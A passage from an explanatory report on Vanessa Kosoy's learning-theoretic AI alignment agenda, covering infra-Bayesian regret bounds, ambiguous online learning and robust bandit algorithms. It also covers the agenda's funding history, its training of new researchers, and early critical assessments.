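The other case has states, so it is closer to full reinforcement learning. The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions, where each action leads to a *set* of possible distributions over the next state and reward. The new bound is

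regret = Õ( H · √(S³ · A · T) ),

while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The improvement arrives late, because the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. If one ignores constants and logarithms and allows for a difference in how the two results scale rewards, the new bound becomes the smaller one after about S⁷ · A episodes. With ten states and two actions, that is 20 million episodes.

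Others have begun to build on the framework. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) recommends the worst-case rule for agents whose models may be wrong or whose surroundings may react to their policy. However, one should expect an advantage on worst-case robustness, since an infra-Bayesian agent tries to maximize it.

### Traps make the guarantee empty

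None of these regret bounds helps an agent in a world with traps. In the framework of Appel and Kosoy, a true hypothesis has to hold in every round, whatever the agent has done before. In the earlier example of two buttons where the first press is final, both buttons give no reward forever after the wrong press. A true hypothesis must therefore allow each button to give no reward in any round, including the first, so the reward it guarantees is zero. Every policy then has zero or negative regret. The theorem still holds, but it does not help the agent choose a button, because either choice satisfies the bound.

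Episodes avoid the problem of traps only if the world resets between them. A simulated robot that falls down the stairs loses only the rest of that episode, but a real one may break and lose every later episode too. The bound does not apply in that case unless the hypothesis already allows for a broken robot. Kosoy criticized episodic guarantees in 2019 for much the same reason, and the newer papers do not combine worst-case hypotheses with an advisor or any other defence against traps.

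### Several answers at once

The frugal universal prior would need hypotheses that describe some features of the world and leave others open. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies how to learn such hypotheses in a very simple setting, where the learner only makes predictions and each hypothesis lists the possible results without assigning probabilities.

In each round the learner sees a situation x and gives a set α of possible labels. It then sees the actual label y. If h*(x) is the set of labels that the true hypothesis allows, the prediction counts as correct when

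y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The learner's set must contain the actual label and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Suppose the learner predicts the next character of a Python program without knowing Python's grammar. If the file begins with "2==", the next character can be "3" or "x" but not "#". If it turns out to be "3", the answer {3, x} is correct. The answer {x} is wrong because it omits "3", and {3, #} is wrong because "#" was never possible. The answer {3} is also correct, since the learner does not have to list every legal character. It could not always learn the full list, because some legal characters might never come up.

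A learner finds out at once when its answer is too narrow, but it may never find out that its answer included an impossible label, which makes some problems harder than they look. For example, suppose a café has an unlimited number of regular customers. One of them always orders tea, while each of the others may order tea or coffee on any visit. The learner has to predict each order without knowing who the tea drinker is. Answering "tea or coffee" for the tea drinker is a mistake that nothing afterwards reveals. The learner also makes a mistake if it answers "tea" for another customer who then orders coffee, but that order shows that this customer is not the tea drinker.

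Over 10,000 visits, the learner could answer "tea or coffee" on each customer's first 100 visits and "tea" after that. Once a customer has ordered coffee, the learner would always answer "tea or coffee" for that customer. The tea drinker causes at most 100 mistakes. Each other customer causes at most one, and only after their first 100 visits, so at most 99 of them can cause a mistake. The total is at most 199. Kosoy's theorem implies that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100, the square root of the number of visits.

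Kosoy proves that, with a finite set of labels, the worst-case number of mistakes for any class of hypotheses either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, or equals the number of rounds. In ordinary online learning, where each situation has one correct label, only the first and third cases occur. She also shows that the café type of problem is closely related to an older one called apple tasting, in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

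Ambiguity can lead to many more mistakes, even when the number of hypotheses is finite. An ordinary learner with 1,024 hypotheses can limit itself to 10 mistakes by predicting so that each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. With ambiguity, the worst case in a café with 1,024 regulars is 1,023 mistakes over about a million visits.

The paper is only a first step towards a frugal prior. It applies to any class of hypotheses, so it does not provide the compositional language that Kosoy is looking for. The true hypothesis may be vague, but it still has to be in the class, and her early attempts to relax this requirement suggested that the standard methods do not work. The optimal algorithm is also impractical as written, because it considers every possible set of labels in each round, and an alphabet of 100 labels has about 10³⁰ such sets. Kosoy leaves to later work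 a version in which each hypothesis predicts a set of probability distributions, which would bring the theory closer to her work on bandits.

### A fast algorithm and its limits

The results above concern how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation. Kosoy's thesis did not cover computing time, and Appel and Kosoy did not know whether any polynomial-time algorithm could match the √T rate of their episodic bound. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a case where low regret and fast computation are both possible. ("Robust" is the newer name for what the thesis called "imprecise".) In this case, the set of arms is a ball, the set of outcomes is another ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis is a system of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. The paper's algorithm runs in time polynomial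 in T and the size of the problem, and its regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

An arm and its average outcome can be written as a single list of numbers, and the true equations confine all such lists to a flat subspace. The learner needs to identify only the parts of this subspace that the adversary uses. It tracks them with an ellipsoid instead of going through the hypotheses one by one.

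In a simpler version of the algorithm, the learner plays one arm n times and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Each stretch increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the learner can stretch it only about log n times. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret over T rounds is about n + T/√n. For a million rounds, choosing n = 10,000 makes both terms 10,000. The full algorithm reduces the regret to the order of 1,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

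This algorithm is strongly feasible in the terms of the 2018 outline, and it does not require the true environment to be on the list. But the setting is narrow and excludes even the small town with its traffic lights, because the possible numbers of trips fill a box instead of a ball and the waiting time is not a linear function of the lights' settings. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalizations of their setting are NP-hard, and conclude that it lies at the boundary of what is tractable.

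NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so practical methods may still do well on typical problems, as they do in deep learning. But unless P equals NP, a proof of efficiency for a broad class of hypotheses will need a further assumption that excludes the hard cases. None of these papers provides such a proof, so the frugal universal prior remains an open problem.

### Shorter works and Kosoy's own ranking

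Between the thesis and the papers of 2025, Kosoy added a progress review below *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Two of the papers she announced there came out in 2025: Appel's generalization of the decision-estimation coefficient and her own work on ambiguous learning. She had expected Appel's results to unite two approaches to uncertainty about computation, infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's logical inductors. Appel's published paper borrows the market from logical induction, but uses it to estimate how an environment behaves, not to assign probabilities to the results of computations.

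The review shows that Kosoy's view of games between agents had changed. Such games are difficult because two learners usually cannot both have the truth among their hypotheses. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other plays some strategy from a given class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. If Bob's strategy is outside the class, Alice's hypotheses do not include it. Kosoy now considered infra-Bayesian haggling, which Hanna Gabor described in May 2024, the most promising approach, rather than any of her own three directions of 2023.

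Kosoy herself concentrated on the frugal prior. Ali Cataltepe had worked out how to account for running time in string machines, one of her candidate languages, by a method Kosoy called "rather elegant". Running time matters because a short description is of little use to an agent if it takes too long to compute with. Other students had drafted a paper on the rival candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, and she hoped to see the paper finished during 2025.

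Gergely Szűcs wrote an interpretation of quantum mechanics based on infra-Bayesian physicalism. The framework is supposed to determine which computations a universe runs, given its physics. Quantum mechanics is a natural test because the best available physics is quantum mechanical. Kosoy listed the article among the agenda's new publications but gave more weight to the repair of the monotonicity principle, because it had been "by far the biggest issue" with physicalism and therefore with PSI.

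Szűcs was also studying hidden rewards, which depend on things the agent does not observe. Suppose an agent must choose between two mosquito sprays to reduce malaria, but never sees any malaria figures. Neither spray is a trap, yet the agent cannot learn which is better, however often it uses them. A theory of hidden rewards has to identify when indirect evidence is enough. Szűcs had started from one of Kosoy's short notes and found combinatorial structures that the note did not describe, but the work was still in progress at the time of the review.

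Kosoy mentions two other ideas that existed only as notes at the time. One is a conjecture that a list of axioms might single out the worst-case rule within infra-Bayesianism. She thinks that, if true, it would largely settle whether that rule is the right one. The other is a mathematical object she calls an ambidistribution, intended to formalize what it means for an agent to control something.

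She also reported several advances on metacognitive agents. She says the framework seems "increasingly important", but that an in-depth analysis is still pending.

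## Funding and host organizations

The learning-theoretic agenda has had little funding. Charitable funds and MIRI paid for it at first, and a British government agency joined them in 2024. Some of the money went directly to Kosoy, and some went through ALTER, the Israeli nonprofit that offered the 2023 prize, or through a related project in the United States.

### MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund

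Kosoy worked on alignment in her spare time before MIRI began paying her. She told Petillo that the money let her spend less time on other jobs, but did not say how much MIRI paid. Filan still introduced her as a MIRI research associate in 2021 and 2022. MATS's undated mentor page, *Agent Foundations*, lists her as a MIRI research associate and a member of ALTER's executive board.

Apart from the $7,500 prize for the 2018 outline, the earliest payment with a published amount dates from November 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives donors' money to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, granted Kosoy $100,000 for independent research on the agenda, with no stated term. The fund's *November 2020* (2020) shows that her grant was more than a quarter of the money awarded in that round, and that the next largest grant was at most $55,000.

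Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the decision, was more excited about this grant than about any other in the round, partly because he had found very few people doing technical work on AI risk whom he wanted to fund. He admitted that he did not fully understand the agenda and had relied mainly on references from researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and elsewhere. Since MIRI was already paying Kosoy, the fund's decision was not entirely independent of MIRI's judgment.

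Kosoy told Petillo that the fund's support allowed her to work on alignment full time. In late 2023 Petillo described her as an independent researcher funded by MIRI and the fund. The total she received from the fund is hard to determine because its public reports are incomplete by design. One of these, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), covers 327 grants paid over sixteen months, and 52 recipients asked the fund not to publish a report on their grants.

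### ALTER and its unawarded prize

David Manheim began setting up ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, in 2021. In June 2022 he announced in *ALTER Israel* that it had launched and had funding for academic and policy work on catastrophic risks. One of its first two hires was a researcher for Kosoy's agenda, according to a summary of Manheim's update. At some point the Center on Long-Term Risk, another grantmaker, gave Lukas Holter Melgaard £9,600 to spend three months summarizing infra-Bayesianism.

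Most of ALTER's income was not for the agenda. EA Forum's reference page *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* lists only one entry earmarked for learning-theoretic work, $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants. It also lists $423,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than $150,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and $320,000 from the Future Fund. ALTER returned most of the Future Fund money. The Future Fund belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

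The reference page dates its totals to July 2022, but Lightspeed made its recommendations in a 2023 round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, some of those recommendations replaced speculation grants, which were unconditional advances that grantees had already received.

 In such cases the recommendation brought the grantee no new money, so the $316,900 may overlap with the $423,000.

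Kosoy announced the prize in September 2022, more than a year before the deadline. An entry had to contain either a new theorem that was hard to prove or an unexpected new definition with a range of natural properties. ALTER cited some of the agenda's main results, including Kosoy's 2017 theorem on forecasting with incomplete models, as examples of what would have counted. Kosoy would pick three finalists, and a panel would then score each out of 16. An entry needed at least 12 points to win the $50,000.

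Kosoy wrote that her main reason for offering the prize was to hire people who would continue the agenda, and winners could be considered for a research post at ALTER. She did not promise contestants any guidance because she wanted to find researchers who needed little. The rules excluded anyone ALTER already employed or supported.

ALTER received only one submission, and the judges found it insufficient, so nobody won. The contest's terms make the low turnout weaker evidence of indifference to the agenda. A contestant had to match the agenda's best work without pay or supervision, for a chance at half of what the Long-Term Future Fund had granted Kosoy in 2020. The people best prepared to do this were probably already working with her, and ALTER's own researcher could not enter. Still, the result shows that a prize of this size could not bring in new researchers by itself.

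### The ARIA contract

By late 2023 Kosoy sat on ALTER's board, according to ALTER's update for that year. She became an ALTER employee in 2024 through a contract with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. On 11 April 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) invited proposals for the theoretical part of a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA wanted formal languages for describing the world, stating safety requirements and writing proofs that a controller meets them.

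Kosoy's work suited this call because such proofs depend on a model of the world that explicitly represents what it leaves uncertain. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists imprecise probability, an older field that includes infra-Bayesianism, among the kinds of expertise the programme brought together. It also lists 22 theory projects, including "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", led by Kosoy at ALTER. The programme has £59 million in total, but the list does not show each project's share.

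The contract was with AshGro, which administers money for projects that are not legal entities. At the end of 2024, ALTER said that it was a subcontractor. It supplied a little of Manheim's time and employed Kosoy, who led the research and managed a team in the United States. ALTER was already separating this work from its own.

The American side had a confusingly similar name. One donation page calls it the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, and another calls it the *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* and places it in San Francisco. It was active before the ARIA contract began to show results. In May 2024, Manheim's *ALTER Israel* (2024) reported "promising directions but no additional concrete outputs" from the American work on the agenda.

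ALTER also needed the contract, since it expected nearly all of its 2025 income to come from ARIA and from work for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. It had hoped for more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but received only a small speculation grant and nothing in the main round. One evaluator said that Israel was not a priority country, and another said that organizations with several priorities were harder to assess. The agenda was pure mathematics, but it had become tied to ALTER, whose fundraising depended on how people judged ALTER's work on biosecurity and AI policy.

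ARIA now lists Kosoy's project as closed, along with six of the 21 other projects. This does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong. ARIA has since redirected the programme towards cybersecurity and cancelled an £18 million plan for machine-learning work. However, when it announced a new programme director, it said that the theory projects' contracts and funding would not change.

### CORAL and the end of MIRI's support

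Kosoy's group is now called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Neither ALTER's updates nor Kosoy's funding bid states when CORAL began or who founded it. The name probably came into use between ALTER's report at the end of 2024, which mentions only the American team, and ALTER (2025), which refers readers to CORAL for news of her research.

The fullest account of the group's finances is an undated bid on Manifund, a website where donors can fund individual projects. In the bid, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for about a year's salary and expenses for a third researcher to join her and Appel. The bid raised nothing. She reported spending about $400,000 over the preceding year, with money from five sources: ARIA, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and one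 of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole pool goes. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy personally, so CORAL never controlled that money.

MIRI is on the list even though it had by then changed course. Kosoy told Petillo in 2023 that MIRI was moving to outreach and policy because it believed too little time remained to develop a theory. She disagreed. She then expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, and she argued that a policy of delay only provides more time, which somebody has to use to develop the theory.

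MIRI's change of course may not have ended its payments at once. ARIA called for proposals only in April 2024, so the twelve months that the bid covers must have ended after that. MIRI could still have made its last payment early in those months, before it gave up most of its technical research. ALTER (2026) did not include MIRI among CORAL's current funders in mid-2026. The support therefore seems to have ended between the bid and ALTER (2026), apparently without either side publicly announcing the date.

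According to ALTER's 2026 update, CORAL is funded until about the end of 2027 by "AISI / ARIA" and Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation. The funding covers Kosoy's team and her salary, which ALTER still pays out. ALTER describes the research as substantively separate from its own work but still helps with administration.

AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. ALTER doesn't name the scheme behind this grant, but it is most likely the Alignment Project, which AISI runs and ARIA helps to fund. The scheme opened in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and their fields include learning theory. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. If CORAL's grant is one of these, it could cover between about two months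 and more than three years of spending at the rate in the Manifund bid. AISI does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, so CORAL may need a different source of funding after 2027.

Kosoy's doctoral work at the Technion, in Shay Moran's group, is part of the same research. Her profile also lists her as research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER, so her work appears under three institutional names.

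### How many researchers the money could support

| Period | Source | Sum | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI Alignment Prize | $7,500 | Prize for Kosoy's outline |
| November 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | $100,000 | Kosoy's independent research |
| 2022–2023 | ALTER | $50,000 offered | Nothing, as nobody won |
| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $316,900 | Learning-theoretic work through ALTER |
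| From 2024, now closed | ARIA | Not stated | Kosoy's project at ALTER |
| One year, undated | Five sources, including ARIA and MIRI | About $400,000 spent | Kosoy, Appel and their costs |
| Until about the end of 2027 | AISI / ARIA and Open Philanthropy | Not stated | Kosoy's salary and CORAL's team |

Summing the column could count some money twice, because the year's spending of $400,000 may include money from other rows. The annual figure is more useful than a total. It comes to $200,000 per researcher, including any employment costs, administration and travel, if Kosoy and Appel were the only researchers on the payroll. It is roughly 0.5% of the budget of ARIA's programme.

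In most years, the known funding could support one to three full-time researchers. Shortages of both suitable people and money seem to have limited this number. Nobody claimed the prize money, and no donor funded the post proposed on Manifund. The first two ways Kosoy listed that the new post could fail were not finding a suitable researcher and hiring one who proved not skilled enough.

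## Collaborators, mentorship and teaching

Suitable researchers are scarce, partly because newcomers have to learn a lot of mathematics before they can prove anything useful. Since 2020, Kosoy and Appel have therefore spent part of their time looking for recruits and explaining the theory to them.

### Why readers gave up on the 2020 posts

In their introduction to the infra-Bayesianism sequence, Diffractor and Vanessa thanked Alex Mennen for comments that made the drafts much easier to follow, and two other readers for help with editing. They warned that the posts build new concepts on earlier ones, as a mathematics textbook does, and that nobody could absorb them in one sitting. They also organized a group reading on a chat server linked to MIRI, partly to find collaborators, and said there was plenty of work ready to start for readers with the right skills.

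Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, thought the theory was very promising but had a communication problem. Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering* (2022), reported that several people had "bounced off" the existing posts, and was tempted to call this nearly universal. Demski had worked carefully through the first three posts and returned to the notes more than once, but still could not apply the ideas with confidence.

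The sequence is difficult partly because of its prerequisites. It draws on topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, and knowing reinforcement learning theory also helps. But even readers with this training gave up. One commenter on the job offer, who had a background in mathematics and had once been excited about rigorous work on alignment, had also given up on the posts and could not tell whether the theory was worth the time without already understanding it.

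The order of the material made it even harder to follow. Diffractor and Vanessa needed more than sets of probability distributions to get an update rule that keeps an agent to its plan, so they began with more general objects. Readers therefore had to understand measures with constants attached before seeing an agent learn anything. Some of these measures give negative weight to some outcomes, although only in intermediate steps.

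Another commenter went back to the sequence and read around the subject, but still could not say in words what an inframeasure was. The commenter wrongly guessed that it was a Bayesian model whose hypotheses are themselves Bayesian agents, and someone else replied with a short explanation. The commenter had also searched for recorded talks and found none, and only then realized that the sequence was original research, explained for roughly the first time. Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs had taken decades to become widely known, and the commenter expected infra-Bayesianism to take as long.

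The authors were still finding better ways to understand their theory. In a later comment on the introduction, one of them expected to be able to explain much of the material better than the posts did, and was writing a "living textbook" to bring readers up to date.

### The hired explainer and the beginners' guides

In March 2022, Demski advertised a job explaining infra-Bayesianism. It required an understanding of all of the mathematics, good judgment about how to present it, and skill in editing. Likely tasks included writing new explanations from the ground up, helping with a textbook and a set of exercises, and working on further posts.

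Some readers suggested offering a prize for explanations instead, and one thought that $50,000 to $100,000 might be needed. Another replied that they would probably not take on such a long and difficult project for only a chance of winning. ALTER's prize later that year drew a single entry, which suggests that others felt the same way. When a reader asked whether anyone had been hired for the job and had gone on to produce anything, the answer was "Yes", with no further details.

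In April 2022, Kosoy also advertised for a mathematician to work on the agenda. Meanwhile, Appel mentored a group at a summer fellowship run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and the group made *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of videos for beginners. Its members first spent about 400 hours in total learning the theory, equivalent to ten working weeks for one person, but viewers of the videos should need less time.

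Appel also worked with Jack Parker and Connall Garrod on a set of problems for people who wanted to develop their own proofs. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) concedes that the posts are "quite a formidable body of work to chew through". *An elementary introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* compares the original to a probability class for mathematics students and tries to cover the same ground at the level of a high-school class, with simple calculations and answers at the back.

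### Gelb's new introduction

Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy no longer recommend their own infra-Bayesianism sequence to beginners. They say its notation is obsolete and they did not design it for teaching, though it still contains some results not published elsewhere. They now send readers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy described in October 2025 as not quite finished.

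Gelb changes the order of the 2020 sequence. After a part on motivation, she teaches ordinary reinforcement learning theory, including regret, traps and learnability. She then replaces single distributions with sets of them, and for two of her five parts she uses only the simplest kind, closed convex sets. The general objects, which the 2020 sequence introduced near its start, appear in her last part, where she needs them for Newcomb's problem and similar problems.

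Her order also suits the direction of the research. In the discussion of the job offer, Kosoy wrote that it was unclear how general infradistributions needed to be. Her first results on learning algorithms pointed to a class even narrower than closed convex sets, while physicalism seemed to work better with a broader one. Someone who wants to prove regret bounds can therefore do useful work without the full theory.

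The fourth part shows why the simple case is useful. In worlds like those in Appel and Kosoy's episodic bound, each action leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state, so an agent can use a much coarser model than it would otherwise need.

Suppose a delivery robot's battery has 100 levels of charge, but the robot's model records only whether the charge is above or below half. A trip that starts above half ends below it with a probability between 0 and 0.6, depending on the exact starting level. An ordinary two-state model would have to use a single probability, which would be wrong for most levels. Gelb's model keeps the whole range, so any guarantee a policy has in the small model also holds for the real battery. She gives an algorithm for finding the best policy over a limited number of steps, and connects these models to games against an opponent.

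In the last part, Gelb has an agent face Newcomb's problem repeatedly, including variants with transparent boxes or a predictor that sometimes errs. She also covers counterfactual mugging. She sets these puzzles within learning theory, which the 2020 sequence does not do, and closes with a theorem on when the best policy for her model is also the best for the original puzzle.

### MATS

Kosoy's main source of trainees has been MATS, a programme that pairs people entering alignment research with experienced mentors. She first mentored scholars in its Winter 2022 cohort. In *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, Kosoy (2023) invited applications for the following winter and linked to three pieces of work from the first group. She said the group's most impressive work was still unpublished and that one of the scholars now held a long-term position working on the agenda.

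She did not name this scholar, but the timing fits Gergely Szűcs, a mathematician with a Stanford doctorate who had worked with her for about two years by early 2025.

On 31 October 2023, Kosoy announced that she had joined the new round of MATS at the last moment. She had also been planning an internship programme to bring researchers to Israel for a short period, but wrote that it was postponed indefinitely because of the war. She suggested that anyone who had considered the internship apply to MATS instead.

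Requests for a self-study guide had become more frequent. Kosoy had a standard list but sent it only to individuals, because she had not read every book on it in full and was not sure each was the best on its topic. In November 2023 she decided a flawed list was better than none and published her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*. It names about fifteen textbooks, mostly with selected chapters, on subjects including computational complexity, probability, category theory, game theory and bandits, followed by research papers on reinforcement learning and then work on the agenda itself. She has kept the list more or less up to date and uses it with her MATS scholars.

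Recruits need an unusual background to know everything on the list. Learning theorists will know the material on bandits and regret, but few will have studied category theory or the lambda calculus, a formal language for describing computation. Someone from MIRI's tradition is more likely to know the puzzles about decision theory than the methods for proving regret bounds.

Kosoy also recorded the lectures she gave to her next MATS group, which she calls the Winter 2024 cohort. She released the videos, edited by Marcus Ogren, in October 2024 and apologized for the sound quality (Kosoy 2024, *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*). The 24 topics cover most of the agenda, from AIXI and traps to hidden rewards, the measure of agency and infra-Bayesian haggling. The playlist leaves out metacognitive agents, which an older talk covers, and physicalism, the theory on which her own alignment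 proposal rests.

### The 2025 course and the programme that did not happen

Szűcs wrote a set of questions for an AI safety workshop in the summer of 2024, then decided with Alex Flint to design a course that would teach people to answer them. A complete course would have been long, so they began with a six-week trial in March and April 2025. Each week had a one-hour lecture, a one-hour discussion and about two hours of problems. Szűcs taught classical learning theory, the groundwork for infra-Bayesianism.

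Applicants had to answer one easy question and one hard one so that the organizers could choose people at a similar level. They did not need a degree, but had to be as capable in mathematics as someone who had completed a major in it. The course cost $200. Participants got back $25 for each week they attended and the remaining $50 when they finished, and ARIA funding covered these refunds. The organizers reported "a very promising number of submissions".

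While they were preparing the course, Kosoy proposed a mentorship programme of her own. She planned to take two to four people from the end of May to the end of August (Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*). They would receive a stipend, have weekly video calls with her, and meet for a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. Formal credentials were optional, but applicants had to have proved original, non-trivial theorems and would also sit a test.

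Interest in the programme was "modest", and Kosoy asked people who had decided against applying what had put them off. One reader had assumed from the timing that the programme was connected to the learning theory course, and was waiting to see the course first. Another, Vinayak Pathak, had wanted to see the list of projects before spending time on an application. Kosoy added nine example projects, including metacognitive agents, string machines and an extension of the bridge transform. Pathak is apparently the researcher who later wrote the 2026 paper on fast algorithms with her, so the call may have brought in a collaborator even though the programme never ran.

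Kosoy cancelled it for lack of funding. She had found fewer candidates than she hoped for, and then could not pay for even two to four of them over one summer, which suggests that the agenda was short of money as well as people.

In October, Kosoy (2025) published recordings of Szűcs and Flint teaching, along with lecture notes and homework, in *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers*. The materials appear to come from the spring course. According to a comment below the recordings, the organizers had no plans for another round, so the course remains available only as self-study material.

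For those ready to begin research, Kosoy recommended her track at PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety. In January 2026 she called for applications to that summer's round, with nearly the same requirements and kinds of project as in the cancelled programme. Another organization ran the fellowship, so Kosoy did not have to raise money for it herself. Exceptional fellows might then get a paid research post at CORAL, if it had the funds.

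### What trainees produced and who stayed

Most of the trainees' projects were small by design. Typically, a trainee took an idea that Kosoy had sketched and explained it in more detail or more rigorously in a post on the Alignment Forum, perhaps with some basic theorems that further work would need. In her 2025 call, Kosoy linked to five such projects by past MATS scholars as a guide to the expected difficulty. These projects are useful to the programme because Kosoy has more ideas than she has time to write up.

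Ali Cataltepe worked on running time in string machines, Hanna Gabor wrote up infra-Bayesian haggling, Szűcs applied physicalism to quantum mechanics, and other students drafted the paper on compositional polytope-MDPs. Ogren wrote the full account of the repair to physicalism. But the authorship of the agenda's main papers changed little. Of the four papers from 2024 to 2026 discussed above, Kosoy wrote two alone, one with Appel and one with Pathak.

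Several years of teaching produced many occasional contributors, but few people stayed full time. In her Manifund proposal, Kosoy listed the team as herself and Appel, who had written the 2020 sequence together. She hoped to hire a third researcher, whom she planned to train. The two-person count excludes people who contributed from elsewhere and anyone CORAL may have hired since.

### Do researchers stack?

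Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, has argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In Soares's experience, skilled newcomers with their own vision push in a new direction and don't speed up anyone else's work. Soares named Kosoy as an example, alongside Paul Christiano and three others, and saw no overlap between her research and theirs.

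Kosoy's isolation from other leading researchers does not show that her programme cannot absorb more people. Another of Soares's arguments, in *A note about differential technological development*, is more relevant to that question. He holds that many people can observe the behaviour of existing AI systems at the same time, while work that depends on finding the right concepts tends to proceed in sequence. In the worst case, progress has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory.

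Kosoy wrote in the 2025 call that her agenda has many directions that people can advance "in parallel", and that it mainly lacks researchers to work on them.

Both could be partly right. Suppose half of the remaining work can be divided among any number of people and the other half must be done in order. Quadrupling the team would then reduce the time to 62.5% of what it was (50% for the sequential half and 12.5% for the rest), compared with 25% if all the work could be divided.

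The trainees' work partly supports Kosoy. Cataltepe, Gabor and Szűcs each made progress on a separate problem. Cataltepe did not need Gabor's results on haggling, and neither had to wait for Szűcs to finish his work on quantum mechanics. Their progress is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that extra people add almost nothing.

The agenda's central ideas have come more nearly in sequence. Physicalism needed infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of incomplete models, and PSI needs physicalism. A realistic measure of agency still depends on the frugal prior, which is not yet available. The history of the expositions also fits Soares's worst case rather well. The first readers struggled with a general and awkward version of the theory, and five years later Gelb could teach a simpler one because its developers better understood which parts mattered.

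Supervision is another limit. Kosoy planned to do most of the mentoring in 2025 herself, and most projects began from her ideas. Each new trainee therefore takes some of her time away from the research the others depend on, at least until some trainees can supervise others. Szűcs's course was a step towards that.

The agenda has never had enough full-time researchers to test Kosoy's claim that a team of ten would progress several times as fast.

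## How others have judged the agenda

Few people know the learning-theoretic agenda well enough to judge it in detail. According to one of her trainees, Kosoy thought that only three people in the world fully understood the infra-Bayesianism posts. Published opinions therefore come from people who have studied the work to very different degrees. Some objections are about what the theorems prove and whether the definitions are right. Others are about whether the results will ever help anyone build a safe AI, and would stand even if the mathematics were flawless.

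### Early readers

adamShimi was one of the first outsiders to work through the theory and write it up. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), a half-hour read, was posted less than five months after the sequence began. It credits the theory with laying the groundwork for learning when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses, and with an update rule that does not throw away useful information. adamShimi found the posts dense, but thought this was because the theory is difficult and that Kosoy and Appel were good at giving intuitions.

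In a shorter summary, another writer credited infra-Bayesianism with an idea already present in older work on imprecise probability. The writer conceded the mistake after someone pointed it out in a reply.

Other readers asked what the theory was for. One noted that the examples offered against Bayesian agents mostly came from decision theory, and asked why one shouldn't keep ordinary probabilities and adopt updateless decision theory. The reply was that nonrealizability is the bigger objection to Bayesian agents. An updateless agent with a single prior still needs the truth to be among its hypotheses, so changing the decision rule would not solve that problem. Another reader thought the theory useful for showing how much is possible in nonrealizable settings, but thought it could be much improved as a guide to practice, with hypotheses that combine easily and reasoning that does not always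 go to the extreme case.

These reactions are brief, and none points out an error in the proofs. Formal recognition is rarer. LessWrong holds a yearly vote on which older posts have lasting value, and Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* was a candidate. She commented that she was not sure why people thought it deserved to be there, since it is only a list for self-study. Kosoy is also on the senior editorial board of the Alignment Journal, which pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Her position there suggests that other researchers respect her, but it is not an assessment of her agenda.

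### A trainee's review

The most detailed outside assessment is a long, mostly critical review from February 2023. The reviewer had a background in pure mathematics and had just spent three and a half months as one of Kosoy's MATS scholars. They did not claim to understand infra-Bayesianism in full detail, but they had read much more of it than most critics and could question Kosoy throughout that time.

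The reviewer had chosen the subject because it was the alignment research closest to pure mathematics, but came to think this was a poor reason. Other mathematicians were arriving for the same reason, looking for problems that suited the tools they already had. The review exempts Kosoy from this criticism because she seemed to believe that the mathematics was the best route to alignment, and would have done something else if she had not.

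The reviewer's main complaint about the mathematics was that it had produced so few results. A newcomer reads an ambitious list of problems, then pages of formulas, and assumes that the formulas solve most of the problems. The reviewer found many definitions and some conjectures, but very few theorems showing that infra-Bayesian agents have a good property that AIXI lacks or that nobody can prove AIXI has. On reflection, the reviewer was not surprised, since the problems are hard and basically two people had worked on them for a few years. A technical companion post, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, works through examples that probe the limits of what an infra-Bayesian agent can learn. It calls the general guarantees provable at the time "pretty weak", but describes it as plausible that the theory brings the question closer to an answer.

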